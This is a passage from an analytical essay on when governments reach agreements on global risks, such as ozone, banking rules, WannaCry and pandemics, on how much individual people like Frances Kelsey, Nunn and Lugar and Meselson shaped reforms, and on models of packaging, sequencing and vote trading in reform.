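In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere, break apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC sprays within about five years, but manufacturers disputed the science and worldwide production eventually rose again.

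The UN Environment Programme started treaty talks on protecting the ozone layer in 1982. In March 1985 the talks produced the Vienna Convention, which committed countries to research and cooperation. It didn't limit any chemical, but it created a legal framework that let governments add limits later. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic base had fallen by about a third, a loss that no model had predicted.

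The discovery of the ozone hole made a slow and invisible danger look sudden and real, but it did not settle the cause. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, some scientists still thought that winds or the solar cycle might explain the hole. Two weeks later, NASA announced the strongest evidence that chlorine was responsible, gathered by aircraft that had flown into the hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later played down the hole's influence on the talks.

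Substitutes were also less ready than people tend to remember. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, largely stopped researching alternatives around 1980 because they would have cost more and nobody had to buy them. In 1986 it supported international limits but said it needed about five years to bring substitutes to market, and it waited until March 1988 to promise that it would stop making CFCs. The company knew which chemicals might work, and the treaty gave it a reason to produce them.

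The interests of the United States, the largest user of CFCs, were clearer. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that, even if no other country took part, cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $1 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The United States therefore had no reason to free ride on other countries' cuts.

The treaty's "start and strengthen" design made it easier to join. Rich countries agreed to freeze their use of five CFCs and then cut it in half by 1998. Developing countries got ten more years. The protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which discouraged free riding. The parties could also vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals the protocol already covered, and the new limits would bind all parties without another round of ratification. In 1990 they agreed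 to end the use of these CFCs by 2000 and created a fund to help poorer countries pay for it. In 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. The world has since eliminated about 98 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1990, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Of the agreements here, this one has the best claim to have lastingly reduced a global danger.

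Many of the substitutes were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. Adding them to the protocol required a formal amendment. Small island states, and then the United States, Canada and Mexico, proposed drafts in 2009. India, China and others objected to the cost and argued that an ozone treaty was the wrong place to address climate change. Governments adopted an amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016. By then better substitutes were available, and negotiators had given hot and developing countries later deadlines. Wilkinson and colleagues use the case to show how a finished draft speeds up an agreement, and note that informal talks let governments explore ideas without committing themselves. The case also shows that a proposal can succeed seven years after it is drafted, without a disaster to prompt it.

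### Banks, ransomware and a pandemic

The financial crisis of 2007–08 hit most of the large economies at once. The leaders of the G20 countries held their first summit in November 2008, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. In April 2009 they turned an existing forum of regulators into the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system. The Basel Committee, where bank supervisors had met since 1974, published standards called Basel III in December 2010. Banks would have to fund at least 4.5 percent of their risk-weighted assets with shareholders' money, up from 2 percent, plus a further 2.5 percent as a buffer.

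None of this was a treaty, and governments put Basel III into effect through their own laws, some of them slowly. The committee finished the standards in 2017, and Britain later postponed most of the last part until 2027. But banks hold much more capital than they did before the crisis, so a non-binding agreement can change more than a binding one. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the response partly to a clear understanding of the cause. This is doubtful, because the members of the official American inquiry could not agree and in 2011 published a majority report and two dissents. Wilkinson and colleagues are more convincing when they point out that poorer countries had little say in rules that affected them.

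In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, which locked users' files and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It disrupted about a third of England's health service trusts and cost the service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. A researcher stopped the spread by registering a web address that the program checked. Western governments later blamed North Korea.

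After the WannaCry attack in May 2017, Britain gave its cyber authorities a larger role, but no treaty followed. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any international body with jurisdiction, and argue that the attack still helped clarify which targets should be off limits to states. The timing only weakly supports that argument, because a UN group of experts had already agreed in 2015 that states should not damage critical infrastructure, and its successor broke up without agreement a month after WannaCry. Governments also had conflicting interests, since those that collect hacking tools have a reason to resist limits on them. WannaCry used a tool that the US National Security Agency had reportedly developed for spying and then lost.

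COVID-19 was far worse than any of these events. It killed more than seven million people by official counts, and Wilkinson and colleagues cite estimates of 19 to 36 million excess deaths. The World Health Organization (WHO) already had binding rules on reporting outbreaks, which governments had rewritten in 2005 after the SARS epidemic, but it could not enforce them. Governments competed for vaccines and argued about whether the virus had come from a laboratory.

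Countries eventually agreed in 2024 to amend the WHO's rules, creating a higher level of alert for pandemics. The amendments took effect in September 2025 for countries that had not opted out. The World Health Assembly adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation. Its central provision is that countries would share samples of dangerous pathogens, and drug companies that took part would aim to give the WHO access to 20 percent of the vaccines and medicines they made in a pandemic. The assembly left the terms of this exchange to an annex. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the annex is adopted, and 60 must then ratify it before it takes effect. As of March 2026 the agreement was not in force, and Wilkinson and colleagues described its commitments on fair access and funding as missing or non-binding. The United States left the talks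 in January 2025 and the WHO a year later.

### Testing the five conditions

The table scores each case by what was true when governments made or rejected the agreement. "Aligned interests" means each of the main governments would gain from the particular measure under discussion.

| Case | Existing institution | Clear cause | Cross-border harm | Aligned interests | Available solution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
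| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Partly | Yes | Threatened | No | Partly | No agreement |
| Hotline and test ban, 1963 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Binding agreements |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Yes | Yes | Threatened | Yes | Yes | Binding treaty |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two binding conventions |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Binding treaty, later strengthened |
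| Financial crisis, 2008 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Non-binding standards, widely adopted |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Slight | No | Partly | Non-binding plan |
| Kigali Amendment, 2016 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Binding amendment |
| WannaCry, 2017 | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No new agreement |
| COVID-19, 2020 onwards | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | Amended rules, and a treaty not yet in force in March 2026 |

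Aligned interests are the only factor that separates the successes from the failures in every case. We should be suspicious of this result because aligned interests, like Kingdon's open windows, are easy to find once governments have signed.

The test ban and the Kigali Amendment provide better evidence, because each proposal failed before it succeeded. The science of fallout and the means of detecting tests barely changed between 1961 and 1963, but in that time the Soviet Union finished a large series of tests and went through the Cuban missile crisis. The HFC proposal had the same institution and much the same science behind it in 2009 and 2016, but objections faded as substitutes improved and the terms became more generous. Both proposals succeeded after the reluctant governments had more to gain or less to lose by agreeing.

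Analysts can judge governments' interests before the outcome is known by asking how much a specific measure would burden each government whose consent is essential, and whether that government could tell if the others were cheating. They can't predict much by asking only whether the countries want to cooperate. The American estimate of the benefits of cutting CFCs existed before the Montreal Protocol. In 1986, analysts could see that a duty to report accidents would be a small burden, and in 1946 that neither superpower would trust the other with its atomic secrets.

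In these cases, a clear cause was neither necessary nor sufficient for a binding agreement. The cause of the Fukushima accident was clear, but governments produced only a voluntary plan. They signed the Montreal Protocol while scientists were still arguing about what caused the ozone hole. The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 probably made cooperation harder, but vaccine shortages would have caused conflict between governments even if they had agreed on the virus's origin.

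Cross-border harm may be necessary for an agreement, but it is clearly not enough, since WannaCry and COVID-19 crossed more borders than Chernobyl did. Its importance is also hard to test because nearly every case involves it. Three Mile Island harmed no other country and led to no treaty, which fits the idea that cross-border harm matters. The contrast between Chernobyl and Fukushima fits it too.

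Having an existing institution seems to affect how quickly governments reach an agreement more than whether they reach one. The IAEA helped governments finish two conventions in five months, but the WHO could not help them finish a pandemic agreement as quickly. Three governments negotiated the test ban among themselves in Moscow.

Of the conditions, "available solution" is the most likely to reflect hindsight. CFC substitutes look available now because companies later produced them, and if the talks had failed, historians might well have blamed a lack of substitutes. A drafted text is easier to identify in advance, and one helped with the hotline, the Chernobyl conventions and the Kigali Amendment. But the Baruch Plan and the Swiss amendment also had drafts, so having a text ready does not ensure that governments will support it.

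These ten cases are all well known, and they leave out events that governments managed to hide. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union had already joined a treaty that banned biological weapons but had no system of inspections. Moscow blamed the deaths on contaminated meat until 1992, and the treaty still has no inspectors.

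## Evidence on how much individual people matter

Most of the reforms in these histories had a prominent champion, such as Senator Copeland for the 1938 drug law. But someone else might have done the same thing a little later, and biographers rarely write about people who worked just as hard for reforms that failed. Suppose 50 people each campaign persistently for a different proposal, and each proposal has a 10 percent chance of passing whatever its campaigner does. About five would pass. Historians who studied only those would find a persistent campaigner behind each one, and might not notice that the failed proposals had them too.

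According to Big Think, the political scientist Gautam Mukunda defines a leader's impact as the difference between what happened and what would have happened under the most likely alternative leader. The same definition works for a senator or a civil servant. Nobody can observe the alternative directly, but researchers can approximate it when chance decides who holds power.

### Leaders who died in office

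Voters and plotters often remove leaders because the economy is doing badly, so an ordinary change of leader reveals little about whether the leader was to blame. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died of natural causes or in accidents. Among 1,108 national leaders who held office between 1945 and 2000, they found 57 such deaths with enough economic data before and after. They compared average growth in the five years before each death with that in the five years after, excluding the year of death.

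They could not simply ask whether growth rose, because it should rise after a bad leader dies and fall after a good one does. The average change was in fact close to zero. They asked instead whether the changes were larger than the country's usual swings, and found that the variance was 31 percent greater than chance would produce. Annual growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. The effect of a leader one standard deviation better than average, meaning better than about five in six, is therefore roughly:

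√(6² × 0.31 / 5) ≈ 1.5 percentage points of growth a year

The 5 is the number of years in each average. The formula assumes that each new leader's quality is unrelated to the last one's. If successors tend to resemble their predecessors, the true effect is larger than the formula gives.

This average combines very different results for autocrats and democratic leaders. Among the 29 autocrats, the estimated effect was 2.1 points a year, enough to make an economy about a fifth larger after a decade. Jones and Olken found no effect among the 22 democratic leaders. The effect was also much stronger for autocrats who ruled without political parties or a legislature. Tsebelis's theory would predict this, since a ruler who needs nobody's agreement can change policy alone.

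Later studies agree that leaders matter but disagree about whether they matter more in autocracies. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, shuffled the order of each country's leaders, keeping the length of each term the same, and checked whether changes in growth matched the real terms better than the shuffled ones. They also found larger effects in autocracies. American governors affected public spending and crime but not their states' prosperity, and mayors had no detectable effect on any of these. But William Easterly and Steven Pennings, whose work Berry and Fowler summarise, estimated that leaders account for at least as much variation in growth in democracies as in autocracies. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, also found that few individual leaders made a statistically significant difference. We can therefore be fairly confident that some leaders change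 their economies, but we can't say which ones.

*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) uses a different source of luck, which is whether an assassination attempt succeeds. In November 1939 a bomb exploded in a Munich beer hall 13 minutes after Adolf Hitler had left. A country where someone tries to kill the leader is probably already in trouble, but whether the attempt succeeds can depend on a trivial change of schedule. Jones and Olken collected 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. They mainly compared successes with failures in which the attacker had fired the gun or set off the bomb. A country was about 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt, and the difference was still there ten years later. Killing a democratic leader had no such effect.

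Part of this difference could come from the failed assassination attempts, because an autocrat who survives one may crack down on opponents. The comparison measures the gap between a death and a failed attempt, not between a death and no attempt.

Neither study measured policy on technological risks. The closest outcome in the 2005 study was armed conflict, which did not change detectably after leaders died, but wars are rare enough that the study could have missed an effect. If a leader halved the annual chance of a catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the change would not be detectable in five years of data. Both studies also cover only heads of government, while legislators, officials and scientists do much of the work on dangerous technologies.

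### Leaders who skipped the usual selection

If every plausible candidate for a job would do the same thing, it hardly matters who gets it. In his 2011 doctoral thesis, *The paths of glory*, Mukunda argued that long careers usually make candidates this similar by weeding out unusual people. He calls leaders who rise this way *filtered*. An *unfiltered* leader has bypassed most of the process and may be very different from the people who almost got the job. Mukunda predicted that unfiltered leaders would be over-represented among both the best and the worst leaders.

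Mukunda tested this prediction on American presidents, using historians' rankings. *Does experience really count for leaders?* (Whitford and Elkind, 2012) reports that he set the cutoff at eight years of national political experience before the presidency. By that standard, seven of the top ten presidents were unfiltered (including Abraham Lincoln and Franklin Roosevelt), as were eight of the bottom ten (including Warren Harding and Andrew Johnson). He classed 19 of 40 presidents as unfiltered, according to NPR's *Decision Time* (2012), which leaves only four among the 20 in the middle. If a president's route to office were unrelated to his ranking, a split this lopsided would occur less than one time in 1,000.

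Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but there are others. Presidents who govern during a crisis have more chances to become heroes or failures, and both Lincoln and Johnson owe their rankings to the Civil War and its aftermath. Historians may also remember dramatic presidents more vividly than competent ones. The classification is also debatable, because Dwight Eisenhower counts as unfiltered despite spending decades rising through the army. In *Picking Presidents*, Mukunda acknowledges that a filtered president can fail badly when the selection process is broken. His example is James Buchanan, who had a very long political career and did little as the Southern states began to secede.

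Lincoln is an example of what Mukunda means by an unlikely choice. In 1861 South Carolina's militia surrounded Fort Sumter, which Union soldiers still held. William Seward, whom Republicans had expected to nominate for president, advised Lincoln to ignore the secession. Other advisers wanted war. Lincoln sent supplies, the Confederates fired first, and the divided North united. Mukunda told NPR that there might not have been a war if Seward had been president. We can't know that, but unlike most runners-up, Seward left a record of what he would have done.

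In an interview with Koch (2012), *The making of a stellar president*, Mukunda called choosing an unfiltered leader a gamble and said that insiders are the better choice on average. He thinks the gamble makes most sense when things can hardly get worse, as in Britain in 1940. Before a technological catastrophe, though, a country still has nearly everything to lose. An unfiltered leader might break a deadlock over safety rules, but might equally abolish existing ones.

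### Frances Kelsey and Estes Kefauver

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sleeping pill, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 2,500 German babies, compared with 17 in the United States, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). The William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States in September 1960. The application included glowing reports from Europe, and the FDA considered it routine, so the agency assigned it to its newest medical officer, Frances Kelsey (Warsh 2018).

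Under the 1938 drug law, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey objected that the evidence of safety was inadequate, and she asked for more each time Merrell reapplied. In February 1961 she read a letter in a British medical journal that linked the drug to nerve damage. She then asked for proof that it was safe in pregnancy, months before doctors in Germany and Australia connected the drug to birth defects. Merrell withdrew its application after that connection became clear.

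Her job required her to review the evidence, but not to resist more than a year of pressure from the company or to ask about a danger nobody had reported. Her training may have helped, since as a graduate student in 1937 she had worked on the animal experiments that identified the poison in Elixir Sulfanilamide. Even UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* gives some of the credit to a handful of colleagues.

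Canada gives a rough idea of what could have happened without Kelsey. Its regulators let Merrell sell thalidomide from April 1961 until March 1962, and more than 100 Canadian babies had birth defects as a result. The United States had ten times as many people, so a similar decision there might have harmed 1,000 or more babies. Another American reviewer might also have refused, but approval was easier and the deadline favoured it. Kelsey has a stronger claim to have been irreplaceable than most people historians credit with a reform. She could also act without persuading Congress, because the 1938 law had in effect given her a veto.

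Kelsey stopped a drug, but the bill to reform drug law came from Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee, who had been investigating the industry since 1959, mainly because he thought prices were too high. It would have forced companies to license their patents to competitors and to prove that new drugs worked. In June 1962, officials and senators met without him and agreed on a much weaker version. Congress had earlier seemed ready to block reform, according to EBSCO's *Thalidomide Tragedy Prompts Passage of the Kefauver-Harris Amendment*.

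In July, Kefauver alerted the press to thalidomide to revive his bill, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The *Washington Post* put Kelsey's story on its front page. Americans also learned that Merrell had given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who passed them to about 20,000 patients in what the company called clinical trials. President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments that October.

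The law required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. *Reform, Regulation, and Pharmaceuticals* (Greene and Podolsky, 2012) describes this as a major new power for the FDA. But thalidomide was an effective sedative, so that requirement would not have kept it off the market. Of the safety rules already in force, the FDA historian John Swann told The World (2013) that "the law did work in this case." Other provisions had more to do with the scandal. Companies now had to wait for FDA approval before selling a drug, however long that took, and doctors had to get patients' consent before testing drugs on them, with some exceptions. Congress dropped the patent licensing that Kefauver had cared about most.

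Some new drug law would probably have passed in 1962 without Kefauver. The Kennedy administration had its own proposals, and a prominent paediatrician, Helen Taussig, was already warning Congress about thalidomide. But without his bill and the hearings behind it, Congress might well have tightened safety testing without requiring proof that drugs work. Kefauver died in August 1963. If he had died two years earlier, before the publicity about thalidomide, there might have been no one to use it as he did.

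### Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar

In August 1991, hardline Soviet officials tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, went to Moscow just after the coup failed. Nunn asked Gorbachev whether he had lost control of the country's nuclear weapons, and the answer did not reassure Nunn. The Soviet Union had nearly 30,000 nuclear warheads and was about to break up.

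That autumn Nunn and Les Aspin, his counterpart in the House, proposed letting the president spend $1 billion of the defence budget on humanitarian and other aid to the Soviet Union. The United States was in a recession, and a Democrat had just won a Senate election in Pennsylvania after campaigning on domestic problems. Support for foreign aid disappeared in both parties, and Nunn and Aspin withdrew the proposal in mid-November.

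Nunn tried again within days, this time with Richard Lugar, a Republican senator from Indiana. They cut the main sum to $400 million and limited it to securing and destroying weapons. The physicist Ashton Carter and colleagues at Harvard had just finished a study of what could happen to the Soviet arsenal if the country collapsed. Carter briefed the two senators, who invited other senators to breakfast to hear the same argument. On 25 November the Senate voted 86 to 8 for the money, and President Bush signed the bill on 12 December, two weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved.

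Nunn's position gave him unusual influence over the defence budget, but it did not oblige him to risk a second defeat on an unpopular cause. The coup helped by making the danger believable, although it had not been enough to save the first proposal. The danger hardly changed between the two attempts, but the proposal became smaller and easier to defend as protection for Americans, and it gained a Republican sponsor and a detailed study.

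The programme later helped to deactivate more than 7,600 warheads, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had all given up the weapons on their territory by the end of 1996. Some of this would have happened anyway. Washington and Moscow had signed a treaty to reduce long-range weapons in July 1991, and that autumn Bush and Gorbachev each promised to withdraw most short-range ones. Congress also passed a broader aid law for the former Soviet states in October 1992, and might have included money for weapons security in it. Without Nunn and Lugar, the aid would most likely have come perhaps a year later. The Pentagon spent little of the money in the first two years, so the delay might have set the work back by less than that. But an early offer of help probably made it easier to persuade the three new countries to disarm.

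### Matthew Meselson

The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had no official responsibility for weapons policy when he began trying to end the American biological weapons programme. He had spent the summer of 1963 as a consultant to the government's arms control agency. When he visited Fort Detrick, the army's research centre in Maryland, an officer told him that germ weapons were attractive because they were much cheaper than nuclear ones. Meselson concluded that the United States, which could afford nuclear weapons, had good reason not to show poorer countries how to make a cheap substitute.

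He spent the next six years making this case to officials, and helped organise a petition against chemical and biological weapons, which about 5,000 scientists signed. When Richard Nixon became president in 1969, he appointed Henry Kissinger, whom Meselson knew from Harvard, as his national security adviser. Meselson sent Kissinger papers on the subject. On 25 November 1969, Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. The international treaty banning biological weapons opened for signature in 1972.

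Meselson was undoubtedly persistent, but his influence is much harder to establish because several other things also favoured giving up biological weapons. In March 1968 about 6,000 sheep died in Utah after the army tested nerve gas nearby, and the deaths led reporters and Congress to look into the biological weapons programme as well as the chemical one. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, asked for a review in April 1969, and Britain proposed a treaty against biological weapons in July. The president's science advisers recommended giving the weapons up, and many Pentagon analysts doubted they were useful. Nixon thought nuclear weapons were enough to deter a germ attack.

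Nixon would probably have restricted the programme without Meselson, though perhaps less completely, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep some capability. Meselson may have made more difference to the decision on toxins, poisons that living things produce. The November announcement left their status unclear, and the army wanted to go on treating them as chemical weapons. Meselson argued in another paper that this would undermine the whole policy, and Nixon renounced toxins in February 1970. Even on toxins, though, other advisers held the same view as Meselson.

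One adviser could matter in this case partly because the president could decide alone. Meselson needed to reach only a few people around Nixon, whereas Nunn and Lugar needed a majority in Congress. But a decision the president makes alone depends on a few people being right. Meselson himself considered the Soviet explanation for the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk plausible in the 1980s. He then led the team that went there in 1992 and showed it was false by mapping where the victims had been.

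### Research on policy entrepreneurs

Kefauver, Nunn, Lugar and Meselson all fit Kingdon's idea of a policy entrepreneur, but Kelsey does not, because she was deciding a case and had no new policy to promote. In Kingdon's own research, entrepreneurs were very or somewhat important in 15 of 23 case studies and unimportant in only three. That count is as vulnerable to hindsight bias as his identification of policy windows.

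Michael Mintrom made a more systematic attempt in *Policy Entrepreneurs and the Diffusion of Innovation* (1997). He studied school choice, which lets parents pick a school outside their local area, across the American states from 1987 to 1992. Unlike most case studies, his included states that did not act on the idea. He asked education experts in each state whether anyone there was acting as a policy entrepreneur for it, then estimated each state's chance of considering and adopting it in each year. States with an entrepreneur were more likely to do both, after allowing for differences such as whether neighbouring states had adopted the policy.

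But Mintrom could not assign entrepreneurs to states at random. People who want school choice have more reason to campaign where they think they can win, so states where reform is already likely may attract more entrepreneurs. Experts may also be more likely to notice a campaigner whose bill is making progress. For example, Kefauver was just as energetic in June 1962, when his bill was failing, as he was that October, but a researcher who interviewed senators in June might have been told that he was stubborn and his cause was lost.

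In 2020 Neomi Frisch Aviram, Nissim Cohen and Itai Beeri published *Wind(ow) of Change*, a review of 229 articles on policy entrepreneurs. It lists the strategies policy entrepreneurs use, such as building coalitions and redefining problems, and finds that these people tend to be persuasive, good at building trust and alert to how others think. Most of the research consists of case studies, so the list is better evidence of what entrepreneurs do than of which strategies work. To know whether building coalitions helps, we would also need to know how often people who failed had tried it.

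The best evidence that a messenger can change policy comes from a randomised experiment in Brazil. Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini, in *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), invited some mayors to a short session about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. A mayor's attendance made the municipality about 10 percentage points more likely to use such letters over a year later. Because the invitations were random, the mayors' prior enthusiasm and the local political mood can't explain the result. But a senator who wants to regulate drug companies has a harder job than these mayors did, because the letters cost little and no industry was lobbying against them.

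## Models of passing several reforms together, in sequence or separately

Nunn and Lugar won funding to secure Soviet weapons by cutting a broad aid plan down to a single purpose. People who want several reforms, however, have to decide how to combine them. They can propose the reforms as a single *package*, in a *planned sequence*, or as *separate bills* introduced at the same time, so that each passes or fails alone. They can also use *issue linkage*, which makes agreement on one matter depend on agreement on another, even if the two have little in common. For example, a country might accept inspections of its laboratories only if its rival lifts a trade ban.

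### Whether the reforms need one another

Two reforms are complements if each is worth more when the other passes. A law that makes DNA companies screen their customers does little without an agency to check that they comply, and the agency would have nothing to enforce without the law. Two reforms are substitutes if each is worth less when the other passes, as with two systems for detecting the same outbreak.

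It can be hard to tell which reforms are complements and which are substitutes. *The interaction and sequencing of policy reforms* (2016) modelled an economy in which it was hard to start a firm, trade abroad or enforce a contract. In the model, better contract enforcement and easier entry for new firms were complements, but freer trade was a substitute for both. The best order put trade reform before contract enforcement.

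The difference matters a lot when the votes are uncertain. If five bills each have an independent 30 percent chance of passing, the chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, so the chance that at least one passes is about 83 percent. The chance that all five pass is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 percent. On average, 1.5 bills pass.

Those are decent prospects if each bill is useful alone, but if the bills are worthless unless all five pass, the campaign will almost certainly achieve nothing. A package with only a 5 percent chance of passing would be about 20 times as likely to deliver all five. For bills that work alone, the package would be a bad choice because it would cut the average number of reforms passed from 1.5 to 0.25.

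In practice, one crisis can raise or lower the chances of all five bills, so the votes are not independent. Suppose there is an even chance of a crisis during the session, and each bill has a 55 percent chance of passing if the crisis comes and a 5 percent chance if it doesn't. Each bill still has a 30 percent chance overall. But campaigners who treat the votes as independent will put the chance that at least one bill passes at 83 percent, when it is 60 percent, and the chance that all five pass at 0.24 percent, when it is about 2.5 percent.

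Passing one bill can also make the others less likely to pass, because lawmakers who have passed the least demanding of the five may tell voters that they have dealt with the problem.

### When only a package can pass

Suppose a cyberattack leads a government to propose security upgrades for electricity companies, telephone companies and banks. Each upgrade costs its own industry 3 and benefits each of the others by 2, since all three rely on one another. Each industry has enough allies in the legislature to block any bill, which makes it in effect a veto player.

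| Reform | Electricity companies | Telephone companies | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity upgrade | −3 | +2 | +2 |
| Telephone upgrade | +2 | −3 | +2 |
| Bank upgrade | +2 | +2 | −3 |
| All three | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Each upgrade would fail as a separate bill because the industry that pays for it would block it, but a package of all three would pass because every industry would gain 1 from it.

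Taking the upgrades one at a time fails too. Suppose the banks' turn comes last. They have already gained 4 from the other two upgrades and would lose 3 from their own, so they block it. The telephone companies expect this and know that they would lose 3 from their own upgrade and gain nothing more, so they block theirs. The electricity companies reason the same way, so none of the upgrades goes ahead.

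The government could promise that the banks will have to comply eventually, but nobody should believe it if the banks can still refuse then. In *Sequencing of Economic Reforms in the Presence of Political Constraints*, Martinelli and Tommasi (1997) used a more general model to show that when governments cannot commit in advance and interest groups have vetoes, only far-reaching reforms can succeed, even if those reforms are quite costly. They meant this to explain why several Latin American countries had chosen radical reform.

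The argument depends on both the vetoes and the government's inability to commit itself. If the three industries decided by majority vote, each upgrade would pass by two to one and a package would be unnecessary. If the government could commit itself, a sequence would work. For example, the first two laws could include a clause that cancels them unless the third passes by a certain date. The banks would then accept the third law, because they would end up with 1 if it passed and go back to 0 if it failed. The electricity and telephone companies would use their vetoes to block any attempt to repeal the clause.

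A package of this kind also needs each industry to benefit from the rules imposed on the others. Banks gain when the telephone network is secure, but AI developers and DNA companies may gain very little from stricter rules for each other. Combining those two reforms would give each industry a loss and hardly anything in return, so both would veto the package.

### When a first step is worth taking

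The example of the three industries assumes that everyone knows what the reforms will do. Dewatripont and Roland (1995), in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, studied the case in which nobody does. They had in mind Eastern Europe's transition from communism, which had no precedent.

Consider a package that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −12. Its expected value is −1, so a cautious government will reject it. Now suppose the government can take a first step that reveals which outcome the full package would have, and can undo that step at a cost of 2. Half the time it learns that the reform works, and completes it for a gain of 10. The other half, it turns back and loses 2. The expected value is:

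½ × 10 − ½ × 2 = +4

A reform that was not worth adopting all at once is therefore worth starting in stages. Dewatripont and Roland found that gradual reforms may be easier to start, partly for this reason. They also recommended ordering reforms so that the early steps create supporters for the later ones.

The value of a first step depends on several factors, which Grigoriadis's lecture slides, *Transition*, set out as formulas. One is whether the government could also undo the complete package. If it could do so at a loss of 6, the package would be worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 6 = +2, and the sequence would have a smaller advantage. Another is the harm a half-finished reform does. If the harm between the two steps is 3, the value of the sequence falls from 4 to 1, and if it is more than 4, the government should not start. Delay also reduces the value of the eventual benefits.

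The first step must also give the government useful information. A result that is misleading half the time is no better than a coin toss. In this example, the result has to be right about 64 percent of the time for the sequence to break even.

Whether a sequence is better than a package also depends on what people are unsure about. In Fernandez and Rodrik's model, voters are unsure only about which of them will gain. Grigoriadis shows that a sequence is then never better than a package, because voters learn nothing from the first step about whether the whole reform is worthwhile.

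The learning argument applies less well to rules against catastrophic risks. A company knows within a year what a new safety rule costs, but if the rule prevents a disaster that had a 1 percent annual chance, nobody will notice the benefit for decades. A trial period therefore tends to make a good rule look worse than it is. The argument works better for steps whose results appear quickly, such as a duty to report incidents, or a trial of whether screening software catches dangerous DNA orders.

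Governments can learn from things other than a trial. In a 2025 presentation, Tommasi listed the idea that "it takes a Nixon to go to China", meaning that people may believe in a policy when it comes from a politician they expected to oppose it. A party that usually fights regulation can show that a danger is serious by proposing rules against it. But reformers can rarely choose who is in power during a crisis.

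### How early success can lose votes

Willems (2012), in a chapter of *Essays on optimal experimentation* written with Sweder van Wijnbergen, argues that beginning a reform sequence with the people who will gain most can backfire, even though it seems a sensible way to win their support for the later steps. In the chapter's basic example, everyone knows that 68 percent of the population will gain from a reform and 32 percent will lose, but nobody knows who the losers will be.

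Suppose there are 100 voters, gains and losses are equally large, and the government reforms one person's industry at a time. At first everyone has a 68 percent chance of gaining, so everyone supports the reform. If the first 37 people all gain, 63 remain, of whom 31 will gain and 32 will lose. Each of the 63 now expects to lose slightly on average, so they vote to stop, and the reform loses 63 to 37 even though it has not yet hurt anyone.

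Willems offers this as an explanation for why Slovak voters removed their reformist government in 2006, even though the economy was growing by 6.3 percent and unemployment had fallen from around 20 percent to 10.6 percent in four years. The theory fits, but voters may simply have been tired of the prime minister, who had been in office for eight years.

Early success can instead win votes if voters are also unsure how many people will gain in total, because good results then suggest that the reform is better than they had thought. According to Willems, success is more likely to lose votes when people already have a firm idea of the total, or suspect that the government deliberately started with the easy cases. He suggests that reforming one region at a time, as China did, can avoid this loss under some conditions. Each region has its own winners and losers, so people elsewhere can learn from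 its results what to expect.

### Vote trading

Legislators who lack a majority for what they want can trade votes. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in 1962 that this is good because it lets legislators exchange votes on matters they care little about for votes on matters they care about a lot. In *The Paradox of Vote Trading*, Riker and Brams (1973) showed that each trade can benefit the legislators who make it, yet all the trades together can leave everybody worse off.

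In a hypothetical legislature, three members represent the districts of North, South and East, and each wants two levees for their own district. A levee is worth 5 to its own district but costs each of the other two 3 in taxes, so it does more harm than good overall. If everyone votes honestly, each of the six levees fails by two votes to one.

North and South then each agree to support one of the other's levees. Each gains 5 and pays 3, for a net gain of 2, while East loses 6. South and East make the same deal over two other levees, and so do East and North. All six levees pass. Each district gains 4 from its own two deals but loses 6 from the deal between the other two, so all three end up 2 worse off. A district that refused to trade would have done worse still, losing the 6 without gaining the 4.

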